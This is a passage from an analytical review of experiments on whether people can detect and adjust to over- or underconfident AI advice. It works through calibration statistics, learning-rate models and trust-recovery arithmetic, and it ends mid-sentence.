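When $h$ is 0.651, an AI that is right 70% of the time agrees with the participant on 50.8% of photographs, and one that is right 80% of the time agrees on 55.6%. The ten-point difference in accuracy produces a difference of less than five points in agreement, so over ten photographs the expected difference is about half an agreement. Telling the two rates apart takes about 675 photographs.

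This calculation is rough. A participant who recognizes the Golden Gate Bridge knows the answer without feedback, so some photographs provide more evidence than the formula assumes. But even someone who recognized all ten would have only ten outcomes, less than a tenth of what the ideal checker needs. If the same photographs tend to mislead both people and the AI, agreement between them is even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

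A person's own confidence is also an unstable standard for judging an AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that users' confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence the AI expresses. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes a related effect among 300 novices who judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. Practice with an underconfident classifier made their own probabilities more cautious, even when they later worked without it. This improved their calibration, because they had started out far too certain. A version of the classifier that expressed much more certainty barely changed their calibration. Such shifts make a miscalibrated AI harder to spot, because its confidence will seem less odd to people whose own confidence has moved towards it.

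The survey question was also hard to answer well. It described a well-calibrated AI as one whose confidence "aligns closely" with its accuracy, and its examples of miscalibration had gaps of 20 points, such as an AI that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time. The real gap was 10 points, so even a participant who estimated it correctly could have called the AI well calibrated.

The first experiment shows that people with almost no evidence assume stated confidence is about right. Anyone who knew that neural networks tend to be overconfident might have done better to assume overconfidence, at least in the 80% group, but they would have been using prior knowledge rather than detecting miscalibration. The experiment does not show whether people can recognize miscalibration from a record that reveals it. A larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy would have tested that more fairly.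 If the AI had stated 95% confidence while being right 70% of the time, an ideal checker would have needed only about nine outcomes, or about 104 photographs judged by agreement alone.

### Telling people about the miscalibration

For their second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people and changed only the practice phase. Before practice, participants read a statement that the AI was unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident. The statement included a definition and an example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. During practice, they learned after each photograph whether their final choice was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own.

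This time 32 of 42 participants (76.2%) recognized the underconfidence and 31 of 42 (73.8%) recognized the overconfidence. But they had read the answer a few minutes earlier, in almost the same words as the survey used, and about a quarter still answered differently. The higher figures probably reflect whether people remembered and believed the statement more than whether they could detect miscalibration.

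The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the feedback, because every participant received both the statement and the feedback. Separating their effects would require one group that received only the feedback and another that received only the statement. Li and Steyvers' dot-display experiment is a better test of learning from experience, because nobody told participants how accurate the AI was.

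Ten outcomes were too few to justify a firm answer. Suppose an AI's average stated confidence is 80% and its true accuracy is equally likely to be 70%, 80% or 90%. After seven right answers in ten, the probabilities of those three accuracies are 51%, 38% and 11%. An AI that really is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten 32% of the time. Yet the survey counted "overconfident" as a success, because the script always gave exactly seven right answers in ten. This favored participants who simply compared 70% with 80% over those who insisted on a 5% false-alarm rate and would therefore have stayed with "well-calibrated".

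### Effects on trust and decisions

Li and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they did not switch to. Their figures are consistent only if the second share includes photographs for which the participant had already chosen the right city. An under-reliance of 73% therefore overstates how often people rejected correct advice.

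| Experiment and AI | Recognized miscalibration | Trust in AI's accuracy (1 to 7) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, underconfident | 28.6% | 4.99 | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 1, calibrated | – | 5.17 | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 1, overconfident | 26.2% | 5.22 | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 2, underconfident | 76.2% | 4.42 | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 2, calibrated | – | 5.01 | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
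| 2, overconfident | 73.8% | 4.42 | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

The AI was right on 21 of the 30 test photographs and wrong on nine. In the first experiment, participants with the calibrated AI switched, on average, to about 5.7 of its right answers and 2.5 of its wrong ones. Those with the overconfident AI switched to just as many right answers but to 3.7 wrong ones. Those with the underconfident AI switched to 3.5 right answers and 2.7 wrong ones. If people started with the wrong city on about 35% of the photographs that the AI got right, they had about seven chances to correct themselves, and participants with the underconfident AI took over two fewer of these than participants with the calibrated AI.

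Participants were thus about five points less accurate with an overconfident or underconfident AI than with a calibrated one, but the advice still helped. From the usual starting accuracy of 65%, they would have ended at about 72% with a miscalibrated AI, slightly above the AI's own 70%, and at about 77% with the calibrated one.

Stated confidence did not affect right and wrong answers alike, which suggests that it did more than make people more or less willing to switch. Overconfidence may have had little room to increase useful corrections because people were already accepting most of them. It is less clear why underconfidence did not protect people from the AI's wrong answers.

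In the second experiment, people who had read that their AI was overconfident switched to fewer of its wrong answers (2.8 instead of 3.7), but also to fewer of its right ones (4.1 instead of 5.6). Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 without this information, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the underconfident AI, none of the changes in people's decisions was significant.

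Li and colleagues' experiments were too small to settle whether the support improved results, though they conclude that it did not. For the overconfident AI, the means and spreads they report imply a 95% interval for the change from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 4.0. In the first experiment, results were 4.7 points better with calibrated confidence than with overconfidence. Groups of 42 were therefore too small to distinguish a useless warning from one that recovers most of that loss.

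The fall in trust is better established. Compared with the first experiment, trust in the AI's accuracy was about 0.8 points lower for the overconfident AI and 0.6 points lower for the underconfident one. The second drop is odd, because these participants had learned from the statement that their AI's accuracy was higher than its confidence. Seeing the AI's errors cannot fully explain the drops, since the calibrated group saw the same share of errors and its trust hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers, and so see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

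Under-reliance was about 4.4 percentage points higher for each point lower on the trust scale. At that rate, the difference in trust between the overconfident and calibrated groups accounts for only 2.6 of the 7.7 percentage point difference in their under-reliance.

Part of the rest may come from the statement itself, which gave the direction of the bias but not its size. Its example of an overconfident AI was 90% confident but right only 70% of the time. Anyone who used that example as a guide would have read their own AI's 80% as 60%, which is below a typical participant's accuracy, and had good reason to reject much of its advice. But by the same logic, people in the underconfident group should have read 60% as 80% and accepted far more advice than in the first experiment. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 44.9% of the time, up from 40.5%, but the increase was not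 significant. They seem to have treated "unconfident" as a reason for caution, when they should have adjusted the AI's confidence upwards.

People may underuse advice that is better than their own judgment even when they know how accurate it has been. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate as before, copying it every time would have improved their accuracy about three times as much. Adding explanations of the AI's answers did not help further, and accuracy was 48.8%.

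### Single answers labelled calibrated or miscalibrated

A later experiment seems to show far greater harm from miscalibration. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. They received no outcome feedback. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for unaided people in a pilot study. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated", but by only 2 when it was "miscalibrated".

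Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" in an unusual way, applying them to single answers. An answer is calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 answers, eight were calibrated in this sense, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence.

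Even a perfectly calibrated predictor gives many answers that would count as miscalibrated under this scheme. If 90% is high confidence and 50% is low, 30 of predictor A's 100 answers in the earlier table would count as miscalibrated: the five wrong answers at 90% and the 25 right answers at 50%.

The result follows largely from the definition. A user who always follows high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will accept right advice and reject wrong advice on the calibrated answers, so accuracy can only rise or stay the same. On the miscalibrated answers, the same user will accept wrong advice and reject right advice, so accuracy cannot rise. Following stated confidence is sensible when that confidence is informative, so a sensible user would show the same kind of gap. The difference between 20 points and 2 is therefore evidence that people follow stated confidence, but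 it does not show that they failed a calibration check. They could have told the two sets of answers apart only if they already knew which advice was right, in which case they would not have needed the advice.

The paper's own bias measures support this. Its index of switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because, under this definition, wrong advice is miscalibrated exactly when its confidence is high.

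An index below 1 also means that people who started with the right answer kept it more often than they abandoned it, even when the AI expressed high confidence in a wrong one. People did worse when the AI was right but expressed low confidence. The corresponding index for rejecting its advice was about 6, so most people who had started with a wrong answer did not adopt the right one. This may be why making an AI look more confident than it was improved people's decisions in earlier work that Fregosi and colleagues cite, though they consider the practice risky where errors have serious consequences.

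The calibrated and miscalibrated answers also came from different puzzles, which every participant saw in the same order. Some of the gap in accuracy gains may therefore be due to differences in the puzzles' difficulty, as the paper acknowledges.

Participants rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful than the miscalibrated advice, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed inconsistencies in the miscalibrated advice, but there are simpler possible explanations. Participants gave high-confidence advice an average rating of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. This preference alone would produce the difference if high confidence accompanied a little over half of the calibrated answers and about a third of the miscalibrated ones. A participant who had already solved a puzzle could also see that a confident wrong answer was useless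 without forming a view of the AI's confidence in general.

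## Learning an AI's bias from immediate feedback

Participants in the city-photo experiments saw either no outcomes or ten outcomes along with a written warning. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers gave people fifty outcomes and no warning, and most learned to use an AI whose confidence was far from calibrated. But they only had to learn the level of stated confidence above which the AI was usually right, which takes much less evidence than learning how often it is right at each level.

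### The dot-display experiment

In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants saw a display of colored dots, an AI's answer about which color was most common, and the AI's stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. Each display had the same number of dots of every color, so looking at it could not help them judge.

Each person worked with one of four versions of the AI. One was a standard version, whose confidence Li and Steyvers raised to make an overconfident version and lowered to make an underconfident one. In the fourth version they reversed the confidence, so that it was high for wrong answers and low for right ones.

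All four groups improved. Participants with the overconfident AI judged 55% of the answers correctly early on and 87% by the end. Those with the reversed AI went from 42% to 69%. Chance was 50%, so people who trusted the reversed AI's high confidence did worse at first than if they had guessed.

Accuracy in this task depends on the hit rate, which is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept. The curves that Li and Steyvers fitted to the judgments suggest that, with the overconfident AI, the hit rate rose a little and the false-alarm rate fell a lot. At the start, a typical participant had about a 70% chance of accepting an answer given with 60% confidence, and an 86% chance of accepting one given with 90%. By the end, these figures were about 32% and 99%. The best cut-off for accepting this AI's answers was about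 75% confidence, so most answers at 60% were wrong and most at 90% were right.

With the underconfident AI, people became substantially better at deciding whether to accept answers at both confidence levels. Their chance of accepting an answer at 40% confidence, which was usually right for this AI, rose from about 59% to 80%. Their chance of accepting one at 10% confidence fell from about 35% to 3%.

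### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain these changes with a model in which a person converts stated confidence into perceived accuracy, meaning the chance they give the AI of being right. The conversion is a straight line in log odds. Write $\text{logit}(c)$ for $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 at 50% confidence, 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. If the stated confidence is $c$, the perceived accuracy $p$ is given by

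$$\text{logit}(p) = b + w\,\text{logit}(c).$$

The baseline trust $b$ raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every confidence level. The sensitivity $w$ is how much perceived accuracy changes with the AI's stated confidence. Someone who believes the AI's stated confidence has $b=0$ and $w=1$. Someone who ignores it has $w=0$, and someone who has learned that the AI is less accurate when it is more confident has a negative $w$.

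After each outcome, both numbers change in proportion to the prediction error, which is the difference between what happened and what the person expected. The idea comes from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a 1972 theory of conditioning. With $g=1$ if the AI was right and $g=0$ if it was wrong, the update is

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-p), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-p)\,\text{logit}(c).$$

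The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the step sizes, and each has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones.

Take a person with a baseline of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69, roughly where participants began. An answer with 90% stated confidence has a perceived log odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of 89%. Now the answer turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the learning rates after an error were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. The new values are

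$$b = 0.60 - 0.46\times 0.89 \approx 0.19, \qquad w = 0.69 - 0.05\times 0.89\times 2.20 \approx 0.59.$$

The next answer with 90% confidence then has a perceived accuracy of about 82%. A right answer would have raised it only from 89% to 92%, because the person expected it and would have learned less from it.

The same error also lowers perceived accuracy at 60% confidence, from 71% to 61%, although the person has seen no answer at that level. This makes learning fast. A checker who kept a separate record for each of ten confidence levels might need hundreds of outcomes, while one who fits a line has only two numbers to estimate. But not every pattern of miscalibration is a line, so someone who learned this way would misjudge a predictor that was calibrated up to 80% and badly overconfident above it.

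The average participant's line changed a lot over the 50 trials. The table's last column gives the confidence at which perceived accuracy is 50%, where a person should switch between accepting and rejecting.

| AI | Baseline trust, first to last trial | Sensitivity, first to last trial | Cut-off at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 to 0.27 | about 0.55 to 2.8 | accept above 48% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 to −1.9 | about 0.55 to 2.8 | accept above 66% |
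| Underconfident | 0.57 to 2.5 | about 0.55 to 2.8 | accept above 29% |
| Reversed | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.59 to −1.2 | accept below 59% |

In the first three groups, the cut-off started at about 25% because people were inclined to accept almost anything. This was nearly right for the underconfident AI, so those participants mainly learned to apply their cut-off more consistently. It was far too low for the overconfident AI, and that group raised it only to 66%, short of the ideal 75%.

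The learning rates are harder to interpret. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after errors (0.46) than after right answers (0.29), while sensitivity changed much faster after right answers (0.55) than after errors (0.05). Both patterns reversed with the underconfident AI. Baseline trust changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14), and sensitivity changed much faster after errors (0.49) than after right answers (0.04). Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the feedback that reveals most about the AI's bias.

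But participants didn't know at the start which AI they had, so they couldn't have chosen suitable rates in advance, and the equations may produce part of the pattern. An overconfident AI is often more than 50% confident when it is wrong, and under the update rule every such error lowers sensitivity. Participants' sensitivity still rose fivefold, so the model can fit their judgments only if errors hardly affect sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to the underconfident AI's right answers, many of which come with less than 50% confidence. The rates may therefore summarize how each group's judgments changed without revealing any strategy.

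### What 60% confidence meant

The "standard" AI was not calibrated. To see why, one needs the relationship between its stated confidence and its accuracy, which follows from Bayes' rule. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, an earlier paper on the same kind of dot task, assume that the log odds of stated confidence follow one bell curve when the AI is right and another when it is wrong. The curves have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If a share $\theta$ of all answers is right, then

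$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{right}\mid c) = \text{logit}(\theta) + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(\text{logit}(c) - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right).$$

This is also a straight line in log odds, so the learning model has the right form for the task. For a calibrated AI, the line has a slope of 1 and passes through zero. With the values used for the standard AI in the 2026 experiment, an answer with 60% stated confidence was right about 96% of the time. In log odds, 60% is 0.41 and 96% is 3.2, so the slope was nearly 8 if a stated 50% meant even odds.

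| Stated confidence | Accuracy if calibrated | Accuracy of the standard AI | Perceived accuracy, first trial | Perceived accuracy, last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | under 1% | 54% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% | 4% | 60% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 96% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99% | 75% | 93% |

The standard AI was therefore extremely underconfident about its right answers. On the same assumptions, it gave a typical right answer about 71% confidence, although answers at that level were almost never wrong. That gap of nearly 30 points is about three times the gap most people missed in the city-photo experiment.

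This happened because the confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped very little. An observer who knows the pattern beforehand would score 97%, so if half the answers were right, the two bell curves were about 3.8 standard deviations apart. A calibrated AI that could separate its right and wrong answers this well would typically report about 99.9% confidence for a right answer and 0.1% for a wrong one, rather than 60% or 70%.

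### A cut-off or a calibration curve

The curves were so far apart that the task needed very little evidence, whereas telling 80% accuracy from a stated 90% takes about 69 outcomes. After seeing five right and five wrong answers, a checker could average the log odds of stated confidence for each kind and put the cut-off halfway between the two averages. This rule would judge about 96% of later answers correctly. Participants with the overconfident AI were still judging 87% correctly after fifty outcomes.

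They fell short because they set the cut-off too low and applied it inconsistently. A person who always applied a cut-off of 66% would have judged a little over 90% of the overconfident AI's answers correctly, so the low cut-off explains about half of the gap between 87% and 97%. Inconsistency explains the rest, since the same person sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected answers that the AI gave with similar confidence.

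People can choose a good cut-off without knowing the calibration curve. Someone who thinks the standard AI's 60% means 60% and someone who knows it means 96% will both accept the answer, and both will score well. In the fitted lines, participants' perceived accuracy at 60% rose from 70% to 80%. But participants gave only yes-or-no judgments, so the model estimates perceived accuracy from how often they accepted. A steep line could therefore mean either that they had learned that 60% was a strong sign of a right answer or that they had become more consistent about accepting anything above their cut-off.

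The difference matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The user described earlier should recheck any answer with less than an 85% chance of being right. The standard AI's answers reach that chance at a stated confidence of about 56%. A user who had learned only that the AI is usually right above 50% would not know this and might recheck hundreds of answers that were almost certainly right. Choosing between two advisers also requires comparable probabilities, which a separate cut-off for each does not provide. Researchers could test whether participants know these probabilities by asking how many of ten answers at 60% confidence they would expect to be right. They could also change the penalty for accepting a wrong answer late in the session and see whether participants move their cut-off far enough.

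People can learn cut-offs in tasks unrelated to AI or confidence. Norton, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments*, showed ten observers tilted ellipses from two categories with different typical angles but heavily overlapping ranges. In one task the observers sorted each ellipse into a category, and in another they set a line to mark the boundary before the ellipse appeared. They received feedback each time. Over many trials they converged on the best boundary, but they kept shifting theirs towards recent ellipses, even though the categories stayed the same throughout a block.

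Norton and colleagues compared five explanations of this behavior. An ideal Bayesian learner, which gives every past ellipse its proper weight, fitted the observers' behavior worst. A running average that gives recent ellipses more weight fitted best overall. The Rescorla-Wagner rule with constant learning rates also favors recent outcomes, like the fixed-step averaging described earlier. In a second experiment, the categories drifted and the observers tracked the change.

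Li and Steyvers' participants worked in a single session, so the experiment does not show whether people would still use a learned cut-off the next day or wrongly apply it to a different AI.

### Reversed confidence

About 44% of the participants with the reversed AI did not learn its pattern. Their average sensitivity started well above zero and fell to 0.01, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. They ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, even though it provided almost all the information they needed.

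If the 44% who ignored confidence were right about half the time, the other 56% must have judged about 84% of answers correctly for the whole group to reach 69%. So people who discovered the reversal did nearly as well as people with the overconfident AI.

Lack of evidence does not explain the failures. *Beyond Accuracy* measures discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It gives this chance as $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. When $d$ is 3.8, the chance is 99.6%. For the reversed AI, this is the chance that the *wrong* answer has the higher confidence. A checker with no preference for either direction could therefore work out the direction almost with certainty from one right and one wrong answer.

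However, people tend to expect a rising line. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. Rising straight lines are easier to learn than falling ones, and both are easier than curves that change direction. In one experiment, each participant learned from the previous participant's answers, and later participants tended to converge on a rising line whatever relationship the first had seen. Lucas and colleagues also note that many learners preserved a falling line when they were shown one, so people find falling lines less likely but still plausible. People probably expect a rising line even more strongly with an adviser's confidence, since the word "confidence" already implies one.

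In the learning model, people who did not learn the reversal differed from those who did mainly in how fast their sensitivity changed. After an error, the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. After a correct answer, it was 0.14 for learners and 0.04 for non-learners. The two groups had similar learning rates for baseline trust. Starting from a sensitivity of 0.59, one error at 75% confidence would lower a learner's sensitivity to about 0.16, and a second would make it negative. The first error would lower a non-learner's sensitivity only to 0.58.

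These numbers describe the failure more than they explain it, because anyone whose sensitivity stayed near zero will have a low learning rate in a model where sensitivity changes only through learning. A low rate could come from a participant who never thought of a reversal, one who dismissed the idea as absurd, or one who was not paying attention. Steyvers, in the abstract of his talk for the MathPsych conference session *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), describes reversed confidence as a boundary on people's ability to compensate. Giving participants a hint that the AI's confidence might be reversed would test how firm that boundary is. If most non-learners then succeeded, their difficulty was in thinking of the possibility.

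### When people can judge for themselves

Participants in the dot-display experiment had no opinion of their own to compare with the AI's answer, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In the earlier experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, one color really was more common, so people could form their own opinion. In each of 100 trials, the 110 participants watched moving dots in four colors for three seconds, chose a color, saw the AI's choice and confidence, had a chance to change their answer, and then learned the correct one. Each participant had one of five AIs, which differed in accuracy and in discrimination, measured as above, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

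The paper also derives how well a person could do by always following whichever of the two, person or AI, was more likely to be right. For a person with constant accuracy $h$, the result is

$$h\left[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\right] + \theta\left[1-\Phi(r)\right], \qquad r=\frac{\text{logit}(h)-\text{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac d2.$$

The first term covers cases where the person should keep their own answer, and the second covers the AI's correct answers that the person should accept. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group's average starting accuracy.

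| AI accuracy | AI discrimination | People alone | People after advice | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People came within about four points of the rule in every group. The rule is a somewhat lenient benchmark because it treats a person as equally reliable on every trial. Someone who also knew when their own answer was less reliable could beat it, as the first group did by a point. Even so, people used the AI's confidence well, and the AI that was right only 55% of the time helped them more than did three of the four that were right 66% of the time. Li and Steyvers did not vary overconfidence in that experiment, so these results concern discrimination. But they suggest that people can learn when to follow an AI even when they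 have their own opinion.

### When the feedback is missing

Participants in both dot experiments learned the outcome immediately. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without immediate feedback. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that has since been retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

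In the most informative of the four experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive either feedback after each question or no feedback. The fifth question was the one the student had been most sure of and had answered correctly, so the model was arguing for a wrong answer. Among students who talked with the model and received feedback, 67% gave in if the model had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so these students showed no sign of having learned from the model's earlier errors.

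Feedback did not make people fully rational about an adviser that was always wrong. In an earlier experiment with feedback, 61% of students still adopted the model's answer to the fifth question, which they were very unsure of, after seeing it get the first four wrong. If every level of accuracy is equally likely at the outset, the model then had a one-in-six chance of being right. With two options, a student without a firm opinion should usually have chosen the opposite answer. Many of these students failed to use the model's consistent errors to choose better answers, as did the people who stopped at zero sensitivity with the reversed AI. The students had seen only four outcomes, though, and the model argued persuasively. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint and gave feedback, only 6% abandoned an answer they were sure of to follow a hint that had always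 been wrong.

The language model gave no confidence figures, so these students were learning about its accuracy, not its calibration. No group received delayed feedback. A user who learns weeks later that an answer was wrong may have forgotten how confident the AI was, and the update rule in Li and Steyvers' model uses both the AI's confidence and whether it was right.

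## Trust after a run of confident errors

The AIs in Li and Steyvers' experiment kept the same bias throughout, but a real system can work well for a while, fail several times in a row and then recover. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) simulated such a failure in a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. A handful of confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. Whether people were wrong to stay cautious depends on how fast their trust should have returned.

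### The betting game

The experiment had 297 participants, who each judged about 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. For each answer, they saw the question, the AI's answer and its confidence, then said whether the answer was right and bet up to 10¢ on that judgment. They then learned the outcome and won or lost the amount they bet. The questions were invented and left out information needed to answer them, so participants had little besides the AI's confidence to base their judgments on.

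In normal operation the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Although the paper calls these answers calibrated, their expected calibration error was about 0.27, because every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. The confidence was still very informative. A person who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged 91% of them correctly, and the 39 people in the control group, who saw only normal answers, judged 92% correctly.

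The other groups saw ten normal answers, then some faulty ones, then normal answers until the end. In the main version, the faulty ones were five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. Further groups, each with 27 to 39 people, saw one, three, seven or nine such errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Earnings per question, from question 19 |
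|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

After five confident errors, participants bet 1.4¢ less than they had earlier. After a single error they bet 0.5¢ less, a difference that could be due to chance. Bets fell no further after more than five errors, but earnings did fall further.

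Someone who bets $x$ cents and judges a share $q$ of the answers correctly earns about $x(2q-1)$ cents per question, so smaller bets and poorer judgments both reduce earnings. After question 40, the people who had seen five errors judged nearly as well as the control group, and about four fifths of their shortfall in earnings came from betting less. Among those who had seen nine errors, more than half of the shortfall came from misjudging answers. They may have learned to distrust high confidence, which lost them money once the AI was working normally again.

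A person who only wanted to maximize expected winnings would have bet the full 10¢ whenever they were more than 50% sure. Nobody's average bet came close to 10¢, even in the control group, so the bets also reflect caution about losing money, and a 5¢ bet doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

### Unconfident right answers and different types of question

In another group, 40 people saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%. Their bets also fell, but by less than after confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe people as more forgiving of underconfidence, although rejecting a right answer costs a bettor as much as accepting a wrong one.

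Some of that leniency is justified. If the AI were calibrated, five right answers in a row at 25% confidence would have a probability of about 0.1%, while five wrong answers in a row at 85% would have a probability of about 0.008%. The confident errors are about 13 times less likely, so they are stronger evidence that the AI's confidence is miscalibrated. Despite their milder reaction, people who saw the unconfident right answers went on to earn only slightly more, at 4.2¢ per question compared with 4.0¢ after confident errors. Since their bets were higher, they must have misjudged more answers or bet more on the ones they misjudged.

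In two more groups of 31, the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made its confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94¢ in that subject and by 0.53¢ in the other, where the AI had done nothing unusual. People therefore judged the AI partly separately in each subject, but the drop in the unaffected subject was still more than half as large.

Biswas and colleagues found a similar spillover in an experiment where the simulated AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel-planning questions and 90% of questions about images. Each additional ten points in a person's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task went with an opening estimate about three points higher on the next. They treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the same system handled all three tasks, and a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence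 about its performance on another.

### How fast trust should return

Beta-binomial updating is a simple version of the ideal checker for someone who wants to estimate a predictor's accuracy. It represents the person's trust as a record of $a$ successes and $b$ failures, which can include imaginary ones that stand for prior opinion. After $s$ further successes and $f$ further failures,

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f}.$$

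A user whose trust is equivalent to 8 successes in 10 starts at 80%. Five errors in a row lower it to 8/15, or 53%. One success then raises it only to 9/16, or 56%, and returning to 80% takes 20 straight successes (28/35). In general, someone who starts at trust $p$ and sees $k$ errors needs $k\,p/(1-p)$ successes to get back to $p$, however much prior experience they have. At 90% trust, five errors take 45 successes to offset.

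Some lasting loss of trust is therefore rational. In the betting game, the value of a bet depended on the participant's chance of judging the answer correctly, which was about 90% for someone who used the confidence well. A participant who misjudged all five confident errors would have needed to judge all 45 remaining questions correctly to restore that record. Even the best rule would have misjudged about four of them, so full recovery was out of reach and the lack of it is not evidence of bias.

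The rule predicts a partial recovery. The share of correct judgments in such a person's record would rise from 60% after the errors to about 76% by question 30 and 82% by question 50. In the group that saw five errors, average bets stayed flat, at 5.4¢ up to question 40 and 5.3¢ afterwards. But a six-point rise in the probability of winning might add too little to a cautious person's bet to show up in a group of 30.

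The number 20 also depends on assuming that accuracy never changes. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes five errors in a row only about once in 3,000 sets of five predictions, so a user who sees this has reason to suspect a temporary fault. A user who gives old outcomes less weight, as in the fixed-step averaging described earlier, would lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80% to 47% after five errors and return to about 80% after ten successes. If faults tend to recur, a wise user might stay wary for longer than this averaging suggests.

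### Signs of excessive distrust

Researchers could change the order of outcomes to test whether distrust lasts longer than the evidence justifies. Suppose two groups see the same 60 answers, but one sees five errors in a row near the start and the other sees those errors scattered throughout. If accuracy is constant and people know it, both groups should end with the same trust. If the group that saw the early run ended with less trust, the run would have had an effect beyond its value as evidence. The betting game did not allow this comparison because its control group saw fewer errors overall.

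Another approach is to compare how much trust changes after a single success and after a single failure, but a larger change after failures does not by itself show a bias. Under the Beta-binomial rule, an error at trust $p$ should lower trust $p/(1-p)$ times as much as a success raises it, which is four times as much at 80%. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* found that pharmacists' trust in a pill-recognition system rose by an average of 2.98 points after a correct prediction and fell by 15.80 after a wrong one, and reports this as a negativity bias. The fall was 5.3 times the rise, which is what the rule would give for someone whose trust was 84%. The changes also became smaller with experience, as they should when each new outcome is a smaller part of the record.

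Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version of the rule that can reveal a real bias. It adds a weight $w_s$ to the record after each success and a different weight $w_f$ after each failure. With equal weights, trust settles at the system's true accuracy $r$. With unequal weights it settles at

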